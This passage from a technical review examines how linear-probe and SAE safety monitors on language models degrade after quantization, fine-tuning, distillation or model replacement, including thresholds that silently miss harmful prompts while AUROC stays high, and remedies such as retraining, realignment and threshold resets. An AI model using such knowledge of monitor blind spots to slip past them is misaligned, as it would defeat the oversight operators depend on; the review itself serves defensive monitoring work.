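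These results also cover only models that passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each of nine candidates to Llama, then checked how often a mapped activation was closer to Llama's activation on the same text than to its activations on the other 4,095 texts. Four candidates succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The other five, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, and they were excluded.

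The excluded models may still have much in common with Llama. Gemma 3 1B worked well in SharedSAE, and Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well between Gemma 3 12B and two other models. For Apertus 8B, another excluded model, the map to Llama was much worse than predicting the average activation, but the map from Llama explained 30% of the variance, not far below the 35 to 41% for the candidates that passed. A few extreme activation values could have caused the poor result for the map to Llama.

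### Missing content, a different split or the method

A feature of model A with no match in model B has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different test:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| B's SAE missed the feature by chance | Train more SAEs on B with different seeds |
| B's SAE splits the same content differently | Predict the feature from a combination of B's features |
| B's activations lack the content | Train a linear probe on B, using the feature's activity in A as labels |

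In the contract example, A's feature has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of B's features but 1 with their sum, so the second test would show that nothing is missing. The third test is the same one used when a carried probe fails, except that the labels come from A's feature. This test doesn't depend on B's SAE.

The results so far suggest that most unmatched features are due to chance or to SAEs dividing the same content differently. Even two SAEs trained on the same model learn many different features, and a new encoder could recover most of a frozen dictionary's features from a model that wasn't used to build the dictionary. There is less evidence that one model lacks the content, partly because few comparisons tested for this directly.

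Qwen's Party feature is one of the strongest candidates for a real difference, since it appeared with every seed and had a clear effect on the model's answers. The similar feature in the DeepSeek model is weaker support than it seems, because that model is built on Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Llama has no linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, not that it lacks the concept. Their evidence comes from steering, which often fails to transfer even where a probe succeeds.

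Training a probe on Llama's activations to predict whether Qwen's Party feature is active on each token could test that claim. If the probe worked, Llama would also represent the content, and an operator could monitor for it in both models. The difference would then lie in how Qwen uses the content when it answers.

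## Do probes and features survive updates to their own model?

A frozen probe is much more likely to work on an updated version of its model than on an independently trained model, because the updated model starts from the old weights and largely keeps the old coordinates. Quantization hardly changes how well a probe separates its two classes. Fine-tuning ruins some probes and barely affects others. A probe used as a monitor can also fail while its AUROC stays the same, if an update raises all its scores and pushes harmless prompts over the threshold.

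### Quantization and fine-tuning compared

Duan trained four types of probe on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. They detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (as opposed to safe ones that only sound dangerous). Duan then froze the probes and ran them on the same test prompts before and after each update to the model.

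Some updates quantized the model to 8 or 4 bits. The others used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 is the product of two matrices with 4,096 × 16 entries each, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duan fine-tuned on general instructions, on safe and refusing behaviour, and on removing personal information from text. Some tests kept the correction separate from the model, and others added it to the weights ("merged" it). QLoRA applies LoRA to a 4-bit model.

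Each test of one probe on one updated model is a cell, and there were 2,520 of them.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

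The study's 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models. Each model contributes 120 cells, one for each combination of four monitors, six layers and five subsamples of the training data. Merging a correction into the weights barely changes what the model computes, and the same cells failed with and without merging, so the fine-tuning results rest on about eight distinct fine-tuned models.

The averages also hide large differences between monitors. Duan gives each monitor's failure rate over all updates together. Only 16 quantization cells lost 0.05 or more, which is few enough to work out the approximate rate for fine-tuning alone:

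| Monitor | Median AUROC before the update | Fell by at least 0.05, all updates | Fell by at least 0.05, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

Part of this ranking comes from the AUROC scale. A probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 36% of its d′ (the gap between the classes in standard deviations) before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The monitors still differ when we measure the loss in d′, since the median drop corresponds to a loss of roughly 32% for personal information and 8% for refusal.

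The refusal monitor held up surprisingly well, given that some of the fine-tuning data was about refusal. Retraining a behaviour evidently doesn't always break the probe that detects it. Duan suggests that the personal-information probe relies on directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning could easily displace. One of the fine-tuning datasets also changed how the model handles text containing personal information.

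### Recovering the lost accuracy

In most cases, the updated model still has the information that the frozen probe can no longer detect. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests that the updates changed the coordinates that represent the information rather than removing it, so a map between the old and new activations should be able to restore the frozen probe's performance.

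Duan ran unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells in this test, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111 without new labels. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

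The standard for a repair was lenient. A cell passed if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. The actual results were much better than the standard required:

| Monitor | AUROC before the update | Frozen probe after a damaging update | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.855 | about 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
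| Harmful requests | 0.951 | not given as a single range | 0.954 to 0.958 |

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information from before the update, such as the probe's depth, its accuracy and the distance between the class averages. When only 30% of the cells could be checked, this method found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods. It did not clearly beat simple averages on a model it had not been fitted on, but it had little chance of doing so because the study included only two models.

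### Probes on distilled models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found far less damage from a much bigger update. DeepSeek had fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four of the pretrained checkpoints, then applied them unchanged to the distilled models.

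The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and unsafe ones use the same alarming words, such as "kill" for both a Python process and a person. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompts absent from their training data.

| Model | AUROC on the pretrained checkpoint | Same probe on the distilled model | New probe on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
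| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column gives the angle between the two models' mean differences. On the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, the angle was 17° to 34° and the AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The probes' AUROC also changed little on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, with changes of −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled models.

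A rotation of 35° is small compared with the rotation between two arbitrary coordinate systems, which would typically leave the old direction almost at right angles to the new one. If both classes are round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the available d′, which is 82% for 35°. A new probe on the distilled Llama has an AUROC of 0.930, or a d′ of 2.09. Keeping 82% of this gives a d′ of 1.71 and an AUROC of about 0.89, close to the 0.897 that Tsatsos measured.

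The loss looks even smaller in the table because distillation made the two classes easier to separate. The frozen Llama probe is 0.033 below a new probe on the distilled model but only 0.011 below its own earlier result. Comparing the probe only with its past performance therefore underestimates the gain from retraining.

The angle alone is not a useful warning sign. Tsatsos computed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts. The probes also kept 88 to 98% of the available d′, somewhat more than expected from the angles. This may be because part of the movement was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so did not affect the score.

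### What could explain the different results

The two studies largely agree where they use the same prompts. Duan's refusal monitor, which also uses XSTest, was the most stable of Duan's four monitors. The least stable was the monitor for personal information, and Tsatsos did not test a probe for that.

But the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a result from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which also used XSTest. Standard probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC after LoRA training on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. Probes lost less when DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning samples, so the content of the training data may matter more than its quantity.

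The starting point may matter too. Tsatsos started from pretrained checkpoints, and the first round of post-training seems to make many concepts easier for probes to read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe for information that OLMo 2 7B must track within a prompt improved from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports lower error for truth probes on OLMo 3 after post-training. Such an improvement can hide the damage done when a concept's direction rotates. Duan started from models that had already been post-trained, so further fine-tuning may have rotated the directions without making the classes much clearer.

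Later stages of post-training often have little effect on probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes trained at successive stages of OLMo. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the final stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (in the 7B model) and 0.83 (in the 32B model) with the direction in the pretrained checkpoint. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning had nearly the same activations as before, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

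The two studies' probes also read different tokens. Tsatsos gave the models plain text and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. Duan used chat-formatted prompts and read only the final token, just before the model starts its answer. Post-training changes how models answer, so activations at that point might change more than those on plain text.

Some evidence suggests that probes survive updates better when they read the positions of the text itself than when they read the last position. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship and found that, at the positions of the text, they lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average between the pretrained and the final model. That would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. At the last position, even probes trained on the final model did worse than probes trained on the pretrained one in four of six model families,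 on at least one set of texts. Shire and Kim found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 raised a harmfulness probe's AUROC by 0.003 when the probe averaged over the user's tokens, but lowered it by 0.048 when the probe read the last position. They also chose a new layer for the last-position test, so the position may not be the only cause of the difference.

Finally, Duan's results average over six fixed layers, while an operator would normally use the best one. Shire and Kim saw AUROC change by at most 0.006 at the best layer but fall by up to 0.106 at other layers. When they used less regularisation, which lets the probe fit its training data more closely, the largest fall was 0.157. No experiment has varied the prompts, token position, layer and training data separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

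### A threshold that no longer fits

All of these results measure how well the probes rank prompts. Tsatsos also reports that, at their default threshold of zero, the probes on the pretrained checkpoints flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%, although their AUROC had hardly changed.

Shire and Kim studied this problem directly. They trained a harmfulness probe on each model, set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model and kept both the probe and the threshold. They did this for 16 updates between public models with at most 9 billion parameters, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. These are five of them:

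| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pretrained → instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, pretrained → supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, both pretrained | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning → preference tuning | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
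| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) A service with a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 daily false alarms to about 150,000. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction across all 18 cases.

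The failure in the last row is more dangerous because people don't report alarms that never go off. The monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before, while its AUROC stayed above 0.97. Duan's criteria for a stale monitor, which use only the AUROC, would not have flagged any of the 18 cases. Duan measured how many positive examples the probes caught at a 1% false-positive rate, but not the false-positive rate that the old threshold produced after the update.

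The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first part of the study. In the second part, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The first part mostly covers the step from a pretrained checkpoint to an instruct model, and the second covers later updates. Shire and Kim also changed the input from plain text to each model's chat format, so the difference doesn't show that updates to instruction-tuned models are safer. In the OLMo 2 case with a 5.9-fold increase, the input format changed along with the weights.

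*The Base Case*, an anonymous submission still under review when Shire and Kim described it, broadly supports the same conclusion. It tested whether probes transfer between post-training checkpoints of the same model, using OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B and a threshold set for 5% false positives. The probes still ranked inputs reliably, but the false-positive rate at that threshold drifted. It drifted less when the updated model had already been through post-training than when it had only been pretrained.

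### How a small shift multiplies the false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The threshold that 1% of harmless prompts exceed is 2.33. If an update adds 1 to every score, a harmless prompt now needs an old score of only 1.33 to trigger the alarm:

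false-positive rate before = 1 − Φ(2.33) = 1%

false-positive rate after = 1 − Φ(1.33) = 9.2%

The order of the prompts has not changed, so the AUROC is the same. An update can also stretch the scores. If it multiplies them all by 1.2, a prompt that scored 2.33/1.2 = 1.94 before the update now reaches the alarm threshold of 2.33.

| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
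|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Add 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |

The false-positive rate is sensitive to shifts because the threshold lies in the tail of the curve, where the number of prompts falls steeply. The shift in the second row is half the distance between the two class averages, and it multiplies the false-positive rate by nine.

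Real updates seem to work in much the same way. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' old scores, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and standard deviation after the update, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. In 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, the estimated change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Many of these rates had barely moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the method succeeded in 17, compared with nine when it used only the shift. The method needs the new scores, so it can explain the change only after the update.

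### Why some fine-tuning moves the scores more

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model, Mistral 7B v0.1, on different data for the same number of steps. They compared Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safe and unsafe answers. After 25 steps:

| | Alpaca | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the average harmless activation | 29 | 51 |
| Cosine of that movement with the probe's direction | −0.001 | 0.041 |
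| Distance moved along the probe's direction | about −0.04 | about 2.1 |
| False-positive rate at the worst layer, relative to the target | 1.6 times | 21 times |

(The distances are in units of each coordinate's standard deviation, and the third row is the product of the first two.)

In both cases, the activations moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. But a shift of 51 is so large that even 4% of it along that direction is enough to push many harmless prompts over the threshold. This is another reason the angle between two models' directions is a poor guide. A monitor's false-positive rate depends on how far harmless prompts move along the probe's direction, and they can move a lot even if that direction hasn't rotated.

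Shire and Kim think that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, but they have not shown that this causes the errors. The errors were largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400, although they had expected more training to do more damage. Each dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Realignment or a new threshold

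A new threshold helps when an update has shifted a probe's scores but left their ranking intact. Many of Duan's probes had lost the ability to rank, and realignment can help in that case.

Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reached. The average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was then 0.98 to 1.02 times the 1% target in all nine cases from the first part of the study. The only label this method needs is that the stored prompts are harmless.

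The new threshold does not keep the extra detections that came with the drift. In the Mistral case, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts after the update, but only by also flagging 15% of harmless ones. With the new threshold, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, slightly below the 40% it caught before the update.

A new threshold also can't restore a monitor's lost ability to rank positive examples above negative ones. The AUROC of Duan's monitor for personal information fell from 0.855 to about 0.715 in the worst updates. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that allows 1% false positives catches 20% of the positive examples before such an update, and a new threshold with the same false positive rate catches 6% after it.

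Realignment, on the other hand, may leave the alarm rate wrong. Shire and Kim fitted maps from the new activations to the old ones and kept the old probe and threshold. They counted a false-positive rate as off target if it was more than 1.5 times the target or less than two thirds of it:

| Updates | Off target with a ridge map | Off target with a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, first part | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
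| Public models, second part | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

A ridge map shrinks the coordinates it can't predict well, which could be part of the reason. If the mapped scores have only 80% of their original spread, a threshold set at 2.33 standard deviations is now at 2.91, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The AUROC stays the same. A rotation doesn't shrink anything, which is consistent with the table. But in another comparison by Shire and Kim, which map gave the better rate depended on how strongly they had regularised the probe, so shrinkage may not explain everything.

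These results are consistent with Duan's, because the probes that Shire and Kim realigned had kept their ranking and so needed no repair by Duan's criteria. There is some evidence that realignment can fall short on ranking too. Shire and Kim describe a second anonymous submission under review, *Fighting the Drift*, which tested probes across the post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and retrained ones appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment without labels often closed much of this gap, but sometimes the realigned probe performed worse than the retrained one, or even worse than the frozen one.

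How well a new threshold works depends on the number and type of prompts used to set it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten scores lie above the threshold, so the true rate will often fall anywhere between 0.7% and 1.3% by chance. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) resets thresholds in one test with just 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target, where a true rate of 3% or 7% would not be unusual. The prompts must also resemble the ones the monitor was originally set for. *The Base Case* reports that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the new prompts came from the same population as the original ones.

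### SAE features after an update

An SAE monitor has the same problems, and it also depends on a dictionary trained on the old model. The early evidence from 2024 was mixed. Tsatsos describes how Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on pretrained checkpoints and used them on the chat versions. For Mistral 7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the old SAE's reconstruction kept 98.85% of the model's next-token performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the old SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

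In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. According to Tsatsos, the old SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7 to 8% worse. Despite the good reconstruction, Galichin and colleagues found that the features' patterns of activity changed, though the features remained relevant. They call this feature drift.

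For a monitor, a change in what a feature responds to matters more than the reconstruction error. After fine-tuning, a feature that was active on requests for malware might also respond to ordinary programming questions. The monitor could then raise many more false alarms, even if the SAE still rebuilt every activation well.

An update can also push a feature just below a TopK SAE's cutoff, so that the monitor outputs 0 even though the feature's value before the cutoff barely changed. A linear probe has no such cutoff before its final threshold, so its score would change only slightly.

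This may be why quantization can harm SAE features even though it barely affects probes. Duan cites another of their own papers, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), for the finding that compression can damage features even when the model's perplexity stays stable. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a common check on compressed models. An operator who relied on it could miss the damage to an SAE monitor.

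Some kinds of compression can also make probes less reliable. Shire and Kim mention another anonymous submission under review that tested pruning, which sets some weights to zero. With two of every four weights set to zero, a frozen harmfulness probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold. According to the submission, a high AUROC after compression also does not guarantee that the model still refuses the harmful requests the probe detects.

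## What must be redone for each new base model?

Most of the human work behind a monitor can be reused when the base model changes. The definition of harm, the labelled prompts and the test sets are text, so they don't depend on how a model arranges its activations. The choice of layer, the probe's weights, the threshold, any SAE and the results of earlier tests are specific to one model, so an operator has to check or replace them for each new one. Replacing a linear probe takes little compute, but replacing an SAE takes a great deal.

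### The parts of a monitor

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public collection of SAEs, lists both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B with 4,096 coordinates per activation, but the older model has 36 layers and the newer one has 32. If an operator switched from the older model to the newer one, a probe built for layer 18 would still run on layer 18 of the new model, but its scores could be meaningless.

A rule for choosing the layer carries over to a new model more easily than a specific layer number. Kramár and colleagues read activations from the layer halfway through the model, which would be layer 18 in Qwen3 8B and layer 16 in Qwen3.5 9B. The halfway layer may not be the best one, so several layers are worth testing.

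Labelled prompts can be reused with a new base model if the label describes the text, such as whether a prompt asks for malware. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model with about 70,000 prompts that Claude 3.5 models had written. Half of the prompts were requests for information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. Some of the test prompts came from people hired to get past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 models, so the training data and part of the test data came from work on other models.

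Labels that describe what a model did are harder to reuse. Kumar's Gemma models sometimes answered correctly despite an instruction to deceive, and a new model would probably do so on different questions. An operator who wants examples of a model's own lies or sandbagging therefore has to generate and label new replies from each new base model.

Old test sets may also leave gaps if the new model accepts inputs that its predecessor could not, such as much longer prompts.

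### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. In one test, they hid harmful requests among whole code repositories. Similarly built harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
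|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens, which dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (200 × 5 − 800)/1,000 = 0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, and it doesn't. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but it also spreads its weight over the whole prompt.

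The rolling probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, which is 5 for both prompts in the example. McKenzie and colleagues had used a simpler version, without the learned weights, in their work on high-stakes conversations.

A probe that keeps only the highest token score is more likely to flag a long harmless prompt, because each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. One variant kept the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned detectors. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The right threshold for such a probe therefore depends on prompt length. An operator whose new model accepts longer prompts should check the false-positive rate on them separately.

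Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Much of the increase came from moving activations in and out of memory. With 4,096 coordinates per token and two bytes per coordinate, a 900,000-token prompt produces 7.4 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. All 3,175 short examples together would take 26 gigabytes if they averaged 1,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads only one layer, because this lets researchers try many probes without rerunning the model.

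Whether the rolling probe is better than Flash depends on how much a missed attack matters. The error in the table weights false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security at 2. With these weights, Flash has the lower error. When Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on missed attacks to 1 and reset the thresholds, the rolling probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. An operator can keep the same weights for the next model, but must again find the threshold that minimises the error.

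### Reusing a probe's design

A probe's design can be reused on another model, but its weights must be retrained. Kramár and colleagues trained the same types of probe from scratch on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news. The attention probe, which had missed most of the long attacks on Gemini, was among the best, with a median AUROC about 0.03 above that of logistic regression. So the best design depends on the inputs as well as the model.

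A linear probe trained with the same settings as the larger probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to the settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Someone rebuilding a monitor could easily mistake such a low score for evidence that the new model doesn't represent the concept.

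For each probe design on Gemini, training from 100 random seeds and keeping the probe with the best validation result typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the best design instead of the averaged linear probe lowered it by 3.9 points. Finding a good design therefore matters more than finding a good seed, and the design is also easier to reuse.

### Reusing the model's own computation

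According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%. They tested two cheaper options that reuse computation the main model has already done.

One linear probe scores each token with a moving average that favours recent tokens, then takes the highest value over the prompt as its final score. It did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. The probe itself used about 0.1%, but this figure is only illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model.

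The other option is to retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. This added about 4% overhead and did about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%. It ties the monitor even more closely to one model, because the retrained layer needs the output of all the layers below it. Cunningham and colleagues measured performance mainly at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which matters more to an operator than AUROC. They caution that nobody had yet attacked these classifiers directly.

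Both studies also used a probe as a first filter, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend for high-stakes conversations. If almost all traffic is harmless, the cost is

total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of second classifier

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. With a probe that costs 0.1%, a second classifier as expensive as the main model, and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost. In Anthropic's tests, the best filters cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

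On Gemini, a probe that passed only uncertain cases to Flash had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. They report in one place that the probe passed on 8% of prompts and in another that it passed on about 3%, so the real saving may be smaller.

A second classifier doesn't protect the system from a probe trained on an older version of the model. If an update raises the probe's scores, more prompts go to the second classifier and the operator notices a larger bill. But when an update lowers the scores, harmful prompts never reach the second classifier, and the bill gets smaller. An operator should therefore also send the second classifier a small random sample of the prompts that the probe clears.

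### The cost of starting again

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 weights and one constant. An SAE with 131,072 features on the same activations has one matrix to detect the features and another to reconstruct the activations from them. Each matrix has about 537 million weights (131,072 × 4,096).

| Component | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 |
| Affine map between two models with 4,096 coordinates | 16.8 million |
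| SAE with 131,072 features, for one layer | 1.07 billion |
| *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B | 19 billion |

*Qwen-Scope* provides two sets for this model, which differ in how many features can be active at once. The last row counts only one set, which has more than twice as many weights as the model itself. Alibaba Cloud reports that the training used 500 million tokens of text. Saving the activations for that many tokens would take about 4 terabytes per layer, or 147 terabytes for all 36 layers.

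Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is larger still. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes, ten models in all. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained more than a trillion parameters, over 11 times the ten models' combined total. The first Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), a suite for Gemma 2, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

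These figures far exceed what a single monitor needs. The Gemma suites cover every layer of many models, and the newer one also includes tools for tracing computations across layers. An operator who wants to monitor a few concepts could train an SAE for one layer, but that is still much more work than fitting a probe. In the largest comparison, SAE probes did no better on average than plain ones. SAEs are easier to justify when researchers also want to look for concepts that nobody has labelled.

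Fine-tuning an old SAE can reduce the training needed for a new one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the SAEs for the chat models by taking those for the pretrained checkpoints and continuing to train them on chats, with replies written by the corresponding Gemma model. This made training faster and kept the two sets of features comparable. The method works because a chat model starts from the pretrained checkpoint's weights, so the result is not evidence that an SAE for Gemma 2 could be tuned into one for Gemma 3.

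An operator who relies on public SAEs also depends on what their makers choose to train. In *Qwen-Scope*, the SAEs for six of the seven models were trained on pretrained checkpoints, although most operators run chat models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs. A future model might therefore have no public SAEs.

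### What to do after each kind of change

The table separates actions that experiments support from those that only seem sensible given the results. A "new version" here means a successor from the same developer, such as Qwen3.5 after Qwen3.

| Change | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Keep the probe and confirm its AUROC | Evidence: the ranking barely changed |
| Quantisation | Check the false-positive rate at the old threshold | Inference: the main study measured only the ranking |
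| Quantisation | Test SAE features separately | Evidence, but from a single paper |
| Fine-tuning | Measure the AUROC and retrain the probe if it has fallen | Evidence: new probes recovered most of the loss |
| Fine-tuning | Reset the threshold even if the AUROC is unchanged | Evidence: false-positive rates drifted in many updates |
| Fine-tuning | Continue training the old SAE | Evidence: practice on Gemma 3 |
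| Fine-tuning | Check again what each SAE feature responds to | Inference from feature drift |
| New version | Search the layers again, train a new probe and set a new threshold | Inference: few tests cover such updates |
| New family | Do the same, and don't apply the old weights directly | Evidence that mapped probes lose accuracy; inference that retraining is worth the effort |
| New version or family | Train a new SAE, or do without one | Inference, supported by the practice of Google and the Qwen Team |

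A new version is the hardest case to plan for, because the operator often can't tell whether it was trained from the old weights. If it was, the old probe may still rank prompts well; otherwise, the new version is in effect a new family. The operator can quickly check the old probe by running it on labelled prompts. An AUROC close to 0.5 suggests that the coordinates have changed, while a high one suggests that the probe needs at most a new threshold. Since this check already runs the labelled prompts through the new model, training a new probe at the same time takes almost no extra work.

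The operator should measure the AUROC before resetting the threshold, since a new threshold can't improve how the probe ranks examples. After any retraining, the operator has to set the threshold again, because the new probe's scores may be on a different scale.

If an operator tries 30 layers and reports the best layer's AUROC on the same prompts used to choose it, the result will be too high. The operator should use one set of prompts to choose the layer, another to set the threshold, and a third to estimate how well the finished monitor works. All three sets can be reused for the next model.

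### Retraining, mapping or reading the text

An operator who changes models regularly has three main options:

| | Retrain the probe | Carry the probe over with a map | Classify the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for each new model | Labelled prompts | Unlabelled texts and activations from both models | Nothing for prompts, new tests for replies |
| Running cost | Close to zero | Close to zero | 0.6 to 25% of the main model's cost in Anthropic's comparison |
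| Coverage | Labelled concepts that the new model represents | Concepts the old probe detected and the map preserves | Anything visible in the text |
| What can fail unnoticed | Labels that no longer fit the new model | Rare concepts that the map loses, and the alarm rate | Anything the model represents but doesn't write |

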